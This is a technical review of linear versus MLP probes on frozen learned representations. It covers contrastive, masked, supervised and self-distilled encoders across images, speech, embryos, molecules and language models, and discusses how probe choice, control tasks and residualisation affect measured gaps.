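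The stabilising terms keep the scores that the loss compares from growing too large. On ImageNet, removing them or any other component lowered linear accuracy and widened the gap, while stronger augmentation did the opposite. This is limited evidence that better contrastive training makes the class easier to decode linearly, because the results on STL-10 only partly agree. Removing the stabilising terms produced the widest gap on ImageNet but one of the narrowest on STL-10, where it did not lower linear accuracy. Chance also accounts for some of the smaller differences. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.2 points. Each row also comes from a single training run, and nobody measured how much the results vary between runs.

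Training without random crops lowers the linear probe's accuracy by 8.5 points and the MLP probe's by 7.7, so the hidden layer recovers less than a tenth of the loss. Training without the stabilising terms lowers accuracy by 4.5 and 3.1 points respectively, so the hidden layer recovers nearly a third. If that result holds up in repeated runs, these terms affect the form of the class information more than augmentation does.

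### Percentage points and errors

A gap of 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 looks minor next to 7.9 points on phones. But the linear probe on CIFAR-10 makes only 8.8 errors per 100 images, so there is much less room for improvement. The share of the linear probe's errors that the MLP probe removes takes this into account:

$$\frac{a_{\text{MLP}} - a_{\text{lin}}}{100 - a_{\text{lin}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{MLP}}$ and $a_{\text{lin}}$ are the accuracies of the MLP and linear probes, in percent. The share is 7.9/35.4 for phones and 1.9/8.8 for CIFAR-10, both about 22 percent.

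| Encoder and label | Linear (%) | MLP (%) | Gap (points) | Linear errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, phones | 64.6 | 72.5 | 7.9 | 22 |
| Deep InfoMax as trained by Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 58.8 | 11.8 | 22 |
| AMDIM, CIFAR-10 | 91.2 | 93.1 | 1.9 | 22 |
| AMDIM, CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.8 | 2.6 | 9 |
| AMDIM, ImageNet | 68.1 | 69.5 | 1.4 | 4 |

The three figures match by coincidence, since the encoders, labels and probes all differ, but they show that gaps of 2, 8 and 12 points can be equally large relative to the errors that could be removed. Gaps can also rank in opposite orders when measured in points and as a share of errors. AMDIM's gap is larger in points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but less than half as large as a share of errors.

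The error share measures progress towards 100 percent accuracy, which may be unrealistic. An alternative is to measure progress towards the accuracy of a network with the same architecture trained with labels. Bachman and colleagues report 71.3 percent for such a network on ImageNet. The linear probe falls 3.2 points short of that, and the MLP probe makes up 1.4 of those points, or 44 percent. For CPC on phones, the figure is 79 percent. By this measure, the gap between the probes on ImageNet is more than half the size of the gap on phones, whereas in points or error share it is about a fifth. The result depends on the reference network, though. On CIFAR-10, AMDIM's MLP probe makes up 80 percent of the linear probe's shortfall against a supervised ResNet-101, but only 44 percent against a stronger supervised network.

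None of these calculations gives the gap in bits, because that requires the log loss of both probes on test items, and these papers report only accuracy.

### Do MLP probes change the ranking of encoders?

Many researchers use probes mainly to decide which encoder is better, and for them a gap between linear and MLP probe accuracy matters only if it differs between encoders. *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer, 2019) tested this on ImageNet with six network architectures and four pretext tasks, which are training tasks whose answers a program can generate without human labels. In three of the tasks, which were not contrastive, the network had to predict how far an image had been rotated, where one patch lay relative to another, or how nine patches had been shuffled. Only the fourth, Exemplar, resembles contrastive learning, because it pulls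 the features of distorted copies of one image together and pushes those of other images away.

Kolesnikov and colleagues specify in their supplement that their MLP probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and trained for 180 epochs with half of the units switched off at random. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so this layer is just wide enough for the MLP to represent any linear probe. They trained the linear probe with L-BFGS, an optimiser suited to convex problems. The usual gradient descent took hundreds of epochs to reach its best accuracy, and stopping it too early would overstate the gap between the two probes.

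The MLP probes brought "only marginal improvement", and the relative performance of the encoders stayed mostly the same. Kolesnikov and colleagues concluded that a linear probe is adequate for evaluation. Their result is good evidence about rankings on ImageNet, but weak evidence about contrastive encoders and little evidence about labels other than the object class. With CPC, a hidden layer adds 7.9 points on phones, which could not be predicted from how well a linear probe identifies speakers.

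AMDIM's ablation table partly tests whether the choice of probe changes the ranking of encoders trained with a contrastive method. Among its seven ImageNet encoders, one pair swaps places. The encoder trained without stabilising terms is 0.5 points behind the one trained without colour jitter on the linear probe, but 0.7 points ahead on the MLP probe. The encoders trained without greyscale and without crops are 0.4 points apart on the linear probe and tie on the MLP probe. The other positions do not change. The choice of probe can therefore change the order of encoders with similar scores, even when the broad order stays the same.

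### Deeper probes on newer image encoders

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained deeper probes on frozen encoders in *How to Probe*, a study of methods that explain a classifier's decision by highlighting parts of the image. The encoders include a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v2, as well as one trained with BYOL and one with DINO, both of which learn without negatives. The probes have up to three layers of B-cos units, which are nonlinear without relu because each unit multiplies its weighted sum by a measure of how closely the input's direction matches that of the weights.

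| Encoder | Linear (%) | Three-layer MLP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 66.9 | 71.3 | 4.4 |
| BYOL | 69.3 | 72.1 | 2.8 |
| DINO | 70.6 | 73.1 | 2.5 |

The models rank in the same order on ImageNet with both probes, but DINO's lead over MoCo v2 shrinks from 3.7 points with the linear probe to 1.8 with the MLP. About half of the lead therefore disappears when the probe can combine features nonlinearly, so using only a linear probe would overstate DINO's advantage.

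The 4.4 points for MoCo v2 are not directly comparable with AMDIM's 1.4. The MoCo v2 probe has two hidden layers instead of one. In a test on DINO vision transformers, going from a linear probe to two layers added 0.8 to 0.9 points, and going to three layers added 1.3 to 2.4. Gairola and colleagues also trained the MoCo v2 probes with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes/no question. With the usual softmax loss, the linear probe reached 67.5 percent, which would reduce the difference to 3.8 points.

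The third reason is that Gairola and colleagues apply the probe to every vector in the ResNet's output grid, which has one vector for each region of the image, and then average the class scores. Experimenters usually average the vectors before fitting a probe. The order makes no difference for a linear probe, because the average of weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. But an MLP can respond to a feature that is strong in one region before averaging dilutes it. Part of the 4.4 points may therefore come from information that the averaged vector no longer contains, rather than from a nonlinear code within that vector.

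The explanations give some indication of what the deeper probes use. The researchers arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured the share of positive evidence for each class that an explanation method placed on the correct image. With one common method, this share rose from 69 to 83 percent for MoCo v2 when they replaced the linear probe with the three-layer B-cos probe. They conclude that the deeper probe extracts more class-specific features. Ordinary MLP probes also raised accuracy, but their explanations often became less localised on ImageNet, so higher accuracy does not guarantee that a probe relies more on the object.

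### Spatial relations in CLIP

In each of these comparisons, the MLP probe recovers at least some class information that the linear probe misses. In the CLIP experiments of *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (October 2026), the MLP probe recovers almost nothing about spatial relations. A program generates the captions from lists of the objects and relations in real photographs, using sentences such as "A cup is on a table". Most captions have five sentences, and each edit changes one relation, for instance from "on" to "beneath".

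The score is accuracy on edited captions minus chance, so with 16 relations it can be at most 0.938. On the last layer's summary vector, the linear probe scores 0.066, or 31 of 242 captions correct, and the MLP with two hidden layers scores 0.086, or 36 correct. The difference is well within the margin of error, since the 95 percent interval for the linear score runs from 0.024 to 0.107. A linear probe on word counts gets 102 captions right.

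Averaged over five ways of splitting the data, the linear probe identifies the relation in only 24 percent of the original captions, compared with 63 percent for word counts, so unfamiliarity with the edited captions is not the main problem. The edit also rarely changes the probe's answer. In one split, the answer was the same before and after the edit for 208 of the 242 captions.

A low linear score could still mean that CLIP stores the relation nonlinearly. The layer-by-layer results are the paper's main evidence against this.

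| Layer | Relation, linear | Relation, MLP | Colour, linear | Colour, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 | 0.039 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.056 | 0.120 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.292 | 0.319 |

The MLP score for the relation drops from 0.214 to 0.053 by layer 10 and hardly recovers. This suggests that later layers do not merely recode the relation, which should have lowered the linear score but left the MLP score high. The MLP score does not reach the linear probe's score on word counts at any layer. Since the relation stays readable at the position of its own word, the paper attributes the loss to the step that condenses the caption into one vector. Averaging the vectors of all the words helps little, giving a linear score of 0.093.

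In the colour columns, colour is almost undecodable at layer 10 with either probe, but both probes decode it fairly well at layer 12, because the summary vector can still collect information from the individual words between those layers. Low scores for the relation at a middle layer would therefore not be enough to show that it is hard to decode from the final summary vector. Layer 12 is the last, so the summary vector cannot collect more information about the relation after it.

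The conclusion has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. The paper does not rule out nonlinear storage in architectures it did not test. The MLP was trained on fewer than 1,000 captions after some were held out for early stopping, so a probe with more data might do better. The linear score also depends on caption length, rising from 0.066 to 0.487 when the caption consists only of the edited sentence, though word counts then reach the maximum of 0.938. Part of the loss therefore comes from fitting five sentences into one vector.

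In a separate benchmark, CLIP had to choose between an image's true caption and one with a different relation. It chose correctly 69.3 percent of the time, while models that saw only the text did no better than the 50 percent expected by chance. CLIP makes this choice by comparing each caption's vector with the image's vector, so the caption vectors must still contain some information about relations.

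## Comparisons with encoders trained in other ways

Another training method might give the same small gap between linear and MLP probes as contrastive training, so the gap alone does not show that the contrastive loss caused it. To find out, experimenters need to fit both probes to encoders that share an architecture and training data but differ in their training objective. Few studies meet all these conditions.

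### Masked autoencoders

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a major source of the idea that other methods store labels less linearly than contrastive ones. In a masked autoencoder, a separate decoder fills in the image patches hidden from the encoder and is discarded after training. With a large vision transformer, a linear probe on the frozen features reached 73.5 percent on ImageNet, while fine-tuning the whole network gave 84.9 percent. Fine-tuning only the last of the transformer's 24 blocks gave 81.0 percent. MoCo v3, a contrastive method for vision transformers, had a higher linear score than the masked autoencoder but did worse when some blocks were fine-tuned. A common interpretation was that masked autoencoders store class information in a rich but nonlinear form.

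However, tuning a block tests something different from fitting an MLP probe. A transformer represents an image as a set of vectors, most of which each represent one patch. Each block has an attention step, which mixes information between vectors, and an MLP step, which transforms each vector separately. When training on the labels changes the attention step, the block can gather information from other patches that the frozen final vector may not contain.

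He and colleagues also tuned only the MLP step of the last block, which gave 79.1 percent. This is closer to an MLP probe, but the step starts from pretrained weights and is applied to its input vectors, whereas the linear probe is applied to its output. Some of the 5.6-point lead over the linear probe could therefore come from information that the frozen step removes. An MLP probe on the same final vector as the linear probe would show how much of the lead remains without that information.

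Their experiments also show how easily the design of the training can change a linear score.

| Masked autoencoder | Linear (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| Decoder with one block instead of eight | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| Placeholders for hidden patches also enter the encoder | 59.6 | 84.2 |

Kaiming He and colleagues explain the decoder's effect by arguing that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels. A deeper decoder can take over that work, which leaves the encoder's output more abstract. The decoder thus has much the same role as SimCLR's projection head, and a low linear score may partly mean that the probe was applied to a layer too specialised for the training task.

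On ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer, linear probes score much higher on contrastive features than on features from two masked methods. *Stare at What You See* (2022) collects ImageNet scores from the original papers: 76.7 percent for MoCo v3, which is contrastive, 68.0 for the masked autoencoder and 56.7 for BEiT, another masked method. But MILAN, a masked method that builds on CLIP, reached 78.9 percent, so hiding patches does not by itself make features hard to decode linearly. The encoders were trained for anywhere from 300 to 1,600 passes over the data, and CLIP learned from captions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

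Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, compared 26 self-supervised encoders and found that masked methods gain more from fine-tuning than their linear scores would predict. They conclude that architecture explains this difference better than the training method does, contrary to the usual interpretation. The masked methods mostly used vision transformers, while many of the others used ResNets. DINO and MoCo v3 exist in both forms, and both gained relatively more from fine-tuning as vision transformers.

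That probably goes too far. They did not test any masked method with both architectures, and MoCo v3's 8.7-point lead over the masked autoencoder in linear probing comes from comparing two transformers of the same size. Still, their result weakens any argument based only on fine-tuning scores. They also found that rescaling each feature before fitting a linear classifier greatly helped some encoders, especially masked ones. An ideally fitted linear probe would not need the rescaling, so poor probe training can account for part of a low linear score.

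### Emerald grading with 37 photographs

Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, trained probes on four frozen encoders with the same ViT-B architecture. The probes graded emeralds by their inclusions, the flaws inside the stone. One encoder had been trained on class labels, and SigLIP2 had been trained contrastively on images and text. The other two were a masked autoencoder and DINOv3, which uses self-distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a slowly changing copy of itself.

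The nonlinear probes were XGBoost and a random forest, which both combine many decision trees. The table gives the AUC (chance is 0.5), averaged over the three grades.

| Features | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.768 | 0.739 | 0.604 | 0.713 |
| SigLIP2 (contrastive) | 0.735 | 0.697 | 0.706 | 0.596 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.636 | 0.551 | 0.713 | 0.603 |
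| DINOv3 | 0.625 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 0.497 |
| Random numbers | 0.474 | 0.434 | 0.689 | 0.403 |

The supervised and contrastive encoders perform best with logistic regression, but the masked autoencoder performs best with XGBoost. Hackett and colleagues suggest that the masked autoencoder stores the grade in a form that linear probes cannot use.

The sample is far too small to establish this. It has 37 photographs of emeralds, with 21 in the clearest grade, 9 in the middle grade and 7 in the lowest. Each probe was trained on 36 photographs and predicted the grade of the one left out. Logistic regression was right only 49 percent of the time on both the contrastive and the masked features, less often than the 57 percent from always answering "clearest". XGBoost scored 0.689 on random numbers, so the masked autoencoder's 0.713 is only 0.024 above a score that arose by chance.

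The two nonlinear probes also give conflicting results. The random forest puts the supervised encoder first by a wide margin and gives the masked autoencoder a lower score than logistic regression does. Hackett and colleagues tested each score against results with shuffled labels, and XGBoost on the masked features passed at the usual threshold (p = 0.023). This test can show that a score is better than chance, but not that one encoder is better than another or that a nonlinear probe beats a linear one on the same features.

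They also edited the 21 photographs of clear stones to add dark deposits. The logistic probe then changed its grade for 8 stones with SigLIP2's features, 4 with the supervised features, 1 with DINOv3's and none with the masked autoencoder's. This fits the idea that contrastive features make visible flaws easier to decode linearly. But the probe already graded poorly with the masked autoencoder's features, so we can infer little about what those features contain from its unchanged grades. The encoders were also trained on different image collections, which could also explain some of the differences.

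### Zebrafish embryos

A larger study clearly shows that probes can change the ranking of encoders. In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 in six ways on about 135,000 unlabelled microscope images of zebrafish embryos. They fitted probes to distinguish ten classes, including normal embryos, dead embryos and embryos in which a chemical had blocked a signalling pathway. For comparison, they fitted the same probes to EmbryoNet, a published network that had learned these classes from labels. The MLP probe had two hidden layers.

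| Encoder | Linear (%) | MLP (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 82.7 | 85.1 | 2.4 |
| MoCo v2 | 81.9 | 83.8 | 1.9 |
| SimCLR | 80.8 | 82.8 | 2.0 |
| BYOL | 77.7 | 81.8 | 4.1 |
| EmbryoNet (supervised) | 76.5 | 88.3 | 11.8 |
| Barlow Twins | 74.8 | 76.4 | 1.6 |
| DINO | 43.1 | 51.6 | 8.5 |

EmbryoNet ranks fifth with the linear probe and first with the MLP probe, while the six self-supervised encoders stay in the same order relative to one another. SwAV, the best of the six, is related to contrastive learning. It sorts views into learned clusters and trains the encoder to put two views of one image in the same cluster, instead of contrasting individual images. SimCLR and MoCo v2, the two strictly contrastive methods, also rank above EmbryoNet with the linear probe and below it with the MLP probe.

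The linear probe's score on EmbryoNet's features is not enough to conclude that training with labels makes classes harder to decode linearly. EmbryoNet also has a different architecture and was trained on more images, covering earlier stages of development. Its own output layers classify 87.1 percent of the same test images correctly, over 10 points more than the new linear probe. If those layers are linear, the probe was badly fitted; if they are not, EmbryoNet's training never required linearly decodable features. A vote among the 20 most similar training images reaches 82.1 percent on EmbryoNet's features, which also suggests that the linear score understates how well they separate the classes.

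Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The test set has 781 images, so the leading scores have standard errors of 1 to 1.5 points. SwAV's 6.2-point lead with the linear probe is fairly secure, but its 3.2-point deficit with the MLP probe is less certain. In addition, each encoder was trained only once.

Another experiment in the study holds the architecture fixed and varies the images as well as the method. All four encoders below are ResNet-50s.

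| Training | Linear (%) | MLP (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 62.0 | 71.1 | 9.1 |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 53.9 | 65.2 | 11.3 |
| SwAV, embryos | 86.4 | 87.1 | 0.7 |
| SwAV, ImageNet and then embryos | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

The two encoders trained only on ImageNet, one with labels and one without, both have large gaps, and training SwAV on embryos almost closes the gap. Here the training images matter far more than the choice between SwAV and supervised training. Longer training may also help. The SwAV encoder in this table trained on embryos four times as long as the one in the earlier table, and its gap is 1.7 points smaller, but a difference of that size could be chance. When Lautenschlager and colleagues added image distortions to SwAV's training one at a time, the gap varied between −0.9 and 2.4 points with no clear trend, even as linear accuracy rose from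 about 72 to over 85 percent.

The comparison with DINO is hard to interpret for a different reason. DINO's low scores with both probes suggest that this training run went poorly, so they provide little evidence about how self-distillation stores labels in general. Lautenschlager and colleagues could not explain why the run went poorly, but they note that DINO was designed mainly for vision transformers.

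### Encoders with little or no gap

In some recent comparisons, nonlinear probes do almost no better than linear ones on any encoder. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of finding and removing concepts in image features from CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINOv2, which is trained without a contrastive loss. For each concept, such as smiling in CelebA, the training set usually had 500 images with the concept and 500 without.

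Zaigrajew and colleagues compared two linear classifiers (a linear SVM and logistic regression) with two nonlinear ones (an SVM with a curved boundary and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify tables of data) on DINOv2's features. All four reached an average AUC of 0.88 over 39 CelebA concepts and 0.91 on photographs of skin lesions. They found no significant difference between the linear and nonlinear classifiers on either dataset.

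The choice of linear method mattered more. A classifier that uses only the difference between the average features of the two groups scored 0.83 on CelebA, 5 points below the other linear methods. Comparing only this classifier with a nonlinear one would have shown a gap that a better linear probe closes. The study did not include an MLP probe, and 1,000 images per concept may be too few for a nonlinear classifier to show its full advantage. But DINOv2's results show that concepts can be linearly decodable without contrastive training.

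Rankings also tend to hold across encoders trained with a wider range of methods. On the SUN397 scene dataset, *RankMe* (2022) replaced the linear probe with a three-layer MLP and found the same patterns for all the self-supervised methods it tested. This is informative because SimCLR's features varied in relatively few directions, which might have left more for a nonlinear probe to recover.

*GENEB* (2026) ran a similar check on 11 models of DNA sequences and 13 tasks. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units raised the average Matthews correlation, a score that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect predictions, by only 0.011. The models' ranking stayed largely the same. Gairola and colleagues' deeper probes also did not change the order of MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO on ImageNet. The main exception, EmbryoNet, differs most from the encoders it was compared with in architecture and training data.

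### Linear decodability without a contrastive loss

Alain and Bengio's image classifiers, which were trained without a contrastive loss, made the class easier to decode linearly from layer to layer. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* reports a similar effect in PatchTST, a network trained to forecast series such as electricity use. PatchTST cuts each series into overlapping patches of 16 time points and turns each patch into a vector with a linear map. One probing task, with a chance accuracy of 25 percent, is to predict which quarter of the volatility range a patch falls in, where volatility is the variance of the patch's 16 values.

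The linear map keeps the information about the 16 values, but variance depends on their squares, which no weighted sum can compute. On one dataset of measurements from electricity transformers, the linear probe was therefore right only 38.9 percent of the time on these first vectors, compared with 99.0 percent for the MLP probe. After the first block, whose feed-forward step is itself an MLP, the linear probe reached about 84 percent, while the MLP probe's accuracy barely changed.

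The pattern was similar for two other nonlinear properties of a patch, and the MLP probe started at 91 to 99 percent across four datasets. The feed-forward step improved the linear probe by 34.5 points for volatility on the dataset above but by only 2.9 on another. A weighted sum can compute whether the last value is higher than the first, and both probes were close to 100 percent on that property from the start.

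PatchTST forecasts with a linear output layer, so its training rewards features that such a layer can use. Contrastive training with a simple similarity score may have a similar effect. The experiment shows that a shrinking gap between the linear and MLP probes is not specific to contrastive training. It does not prove that the linear output layer causes the gap to shrink, because the study did not train a version with a nonlinear one.

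### Do linear scores predict performance on other tasks?

Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, found that linear-probe scores were a poor guide to fine-tuning scores. They compared 18 methods on 19 tasks, with 1,000 labelled examples per task. Linear probing and fine-tuning often ranked the methods similarly on natural photographs, but often ranked them differently on medical and aerial images and on tasks such as counting objects or judging distance.

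Zhai and colleagues found that features from a GAN, a network trained to generate images, beat those from two self-supervised methods with a linear classifier, but that both self-supervised methods were well ahead after fine-tuning. They inferred that self-supervised features can be useful without being linearly separable. However, fine-tuning changes the features, so it cannot show that the original ones encoded the label nonlinearly. The study also predates SimCLR and MoCo, and none of its self-supervised methods, which were those Kolesnikov and colleagues had tested, uses InfoNCE.

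Marks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion five years later. They ranked their 26 encoders by several measures on ImageNet and compared these rankings with results on eleven other datasets. Linear probing predicted those results best on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A vote among the most similar images was nearly as good, at 0.84.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Marks and colleagues tested only image classification, mostly of everyday objects, animals and plants, while in the earlier study the linear probe did worst on tasks very different from these. The average reported by Marks and colleagues also counts linear probing and similarity votes on the new datasets as outcomes, which favours a probe as the predictor. Fine-tuning on 10 percent of ImageNet's labels was the best predictor of results after fine-tuning on a new dataset. The correlations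 were lower when the new images showed ImageNet's classes in a different style, such as drawings instead of photographs.

The zebrafish study includes a small, recent test of transfer to a new laboratory. On the original images, SwAV with a linear classifier was 86.4 percent accurate and the complete EmbryoNet was 87.1 percent accurate. On 696 images from another microscope, with no retraining, accuracy was 81.3 percent for SwAV and 75.9 percent for EmbryoNet. Lautenschlager and colleagues then used the new images to train XGBoost on each encoder's frozen features. Accuracy rose to 98.3 percent for SwAV and 99.1 percent for EmbryoNet, a difference of about six images.

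## Studies of the probes themselves: false gaps and hidden gaps

A probe's accuracy depends on its own size and training as well as on the encoder. An MLP probe can beat a linear probe because it learned the task mostly by itself, or because the linear probe stopped training too early. Such a gap is false in that it is poor evidence of how the encoder stores the label. A gap can also stay hidden, for instance when the MLP probe is too narrow to use a nonlinear code in the features. Much of the evidence on these problems comes from language models and other encoders trained without a contrastive loss, but the probes have the same form on any features.

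### What a probe can learn by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a task a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector of 1,024 numbers, and trained probes to predict from this vector which of 45 part-of-speech tags the word has. They then built a control task by assigning a random tag to each word in the vocabulary. If "cat" gets the adverb tag, every "cat" in the data counts as an adverb. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

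| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The MLP with 1,000 hidden units beats the ordinary linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. The hidden layer mostly adds capacity to memorise, which Hewitt and Liang suggest may also explain the small gain on real tags.

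The two 10-dimensional probes each have about 10,700 weights and differ only in the ReLU step, which adds 0.2 points on real tags and 16.6 on random ones. The ordinary linear probe has more than four times as many weights as the small MLP but learns fewer of the random tags, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise.

In a second task, the probes had to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 percent, and an MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3. Hewitt and Liang then chose a penalty on large weights for each probe, considering both selectivity and accuracy. The bilinear probe rose to 91.0 percent and the MLP fell to 90.5, turning the MLP's 3.3-point lead into a 0.5-point deficit. An MLP with two hidden layers still reached 92.8 percent, and Hewitt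 and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe misses some of the syntax in the features. Dropout, the most common way of restraining a probe, did little to improve the selectivity of MLPs.

The MLP probe labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined one clue that the word was a name with another that it was plural. If so, the MLP went beyond the features by making this combination itself.

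Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always gets the same random tag, so the best model for that task just memorises each word's tag. High accuracy on random tags shows only that an MLP could have memorised the real ones.

Control accuracy also depends on the features. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked selective by another measure still scored 74.5 percent on random tags, so the paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a control task. Consistent with this, MLP probes on ELMo in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) scored 95 percent on random tags with the initial word vectors and 82 percent with the second layer, where a word's identity is probably harder to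 recover. Selectivity is thus more useful for comparing two probes on the same features than for comparing encoders.

Photographs need a different control. Most appear only once in a dataset, so if each gets its own random label, both probes will be at chance on new photographs. The random labels have to depend on something that recurs across photographs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed, which happens more often for states from early in the chain. One control gives each position in the chain a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, so they learned more than the position.

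CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 categories of five, such as flowers and fish. To test contrastive image features, an experimenter could train both probes to predict these categories, and then to predict 20 random groups of five classes. If the MLP probe's lead over the linear probe is as large on the real categories as on the random groups, the encoder has probably done little to make related classes easy to group.

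### Raw inputs and untrained encoders

A hidden layer can help even without an encoder. Chung, Hsu and colleagues (*An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, 2019) trained CPC encoders on 360 hours of speech and used a linear probe to classify phones in a different set of recordings. They also trained classifiers directly on the spectrogram, which gives the strength of each 25-millisecond stretch of sound in 80 frequency bands.

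| Input to the probe | Probe | Phone errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | Linear | 50.0 |
| Spectrogram | MLP, one hidden layer | 43.4 |
| Spectrogram | MLP, three hidden layers | 41.3 |
| Best CPC features | Linear | 42.1 |

Adding one hidden layer to a probe on the spectrogram lowers the error by 6.6 points, and a spectrogram probe with three hidden layers does slightly better than a linear probe on the best CPC features. A small network trained on labels can therefore learn most of what this CPC encoder contributed to the linear probe's score. The encoder can still be useful when labels are scarce, because it learned its nonlinear steps without them.

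This result also affects how to interpret the 7.9-point gap between linear and MLP probes that van den Oord and colleagues found on CPC features. They did not report an MLP probe on MFCCs or on an untrained network. A hidden layer might have helped as much there, in which case the gap would reflect how hard phones are to classify linearly in general. Chung and colleagues, conversely, did not fit an MLP to their CPC features. A full check requires fitting both probes to both the raw input and the encoder's features. If the gap is smaller on the features, and the MLP's accuracy is no lower there, the encoder has done some of the nonlinear processing that the MLP would otherwise do.

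A second baseline is an untrained encoder with the same architecture as the trained one. It shows what the architecture alone does to the input. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained recurrent layers with an untrained recurrent network but kept ELMo's trained vectors for single words.

| Features | Part of speech, linear (%) | Part of speech, MLP (%) | Dependency, bilinear (%) | Dependency, MLP (%) |
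|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 97.1 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 84.5 | 89.5 |

Both gaps are largest on the untrained network, at 0.8 and 6.6 points. The 5.0-point dependency gap at layer 2 is therefore smaller than it would have been without training, but an experimenter who saw only that gap might conclude that training had produced a nonlinear code for syntax.

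### Gaps that appear when something is removed

When a label is correlated with a variable that experimenters want to exclude, they often use linear regression to predict every feature from that variable and keep only the residuals, the parts that the regression could not predict. This can create a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) examines what networks that predict molecular properties encode about a molecule's shape. To isolate this information, Steier removed the molecule's composition, represented by the shares of five elements and the number of atoms, from the networks' features. He tested the removal by trying to predict the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from the residuals. Ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, had an $R^2$ of about zero for all six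 networks tested, while boosted decision trees, a nonlinear probe, reached 0.68 to 0.95.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let a variable $c$ take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and let the encoder have one feature, $c^3$. The best linear prediction of the feature is $3.4c$, which leaves the following residuals:

| $c$ | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature $c^3$ | −8 | −1 | 1 | 8 |
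| Residual $c^3 - 3.4c$ | −1.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 1.2 |

Before the removal, a linear probe on $c^3$ would have explained most of the variance in $c$. The residual has zero correlation with $c$, so a linear probe can't predict $c$ from it. But each value of $c$ gives a different residual, so a decision tree can recover $c$ exactly.

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for residuals. But the trees found real information, because linear regression removes only linear traces. Since the subtraction removed the linear part, the gap doesn't show that the network had stored composition nonlinearly.

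To detect the problem, the experimenter can run both probes on the variable that was supposed to be removed. A safer design compares only items with the same value of that variable. Steier did this with isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Isomers can't be told apart by composition, but for the best network, a linear classifier on the residuals picked the isomer with the higher value of an electronic property 94.6 percent of the time. With speech features, the equivalent would be comparing phones from the same speaker instead of subtracting a linear estimate of the voice.

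### Probes that have not finished training

Training the linear probe badly makes the measured gap between it and the MLP probe too large. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that their linear probes needed hundreds of passes over the data with gradient descent, and that accuracy depended strongly on the learning-rate schedule. In separate runs, they first cut the rate after 30, 120 or 480 passes, and the shorter runs stopped too soon.

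Their main comparison with MLP probes has the opposite risk, because they used gradient descent only for the MLP and trained it on a single schedule. If the MLP also needed longer training, its small lead understates the gap.

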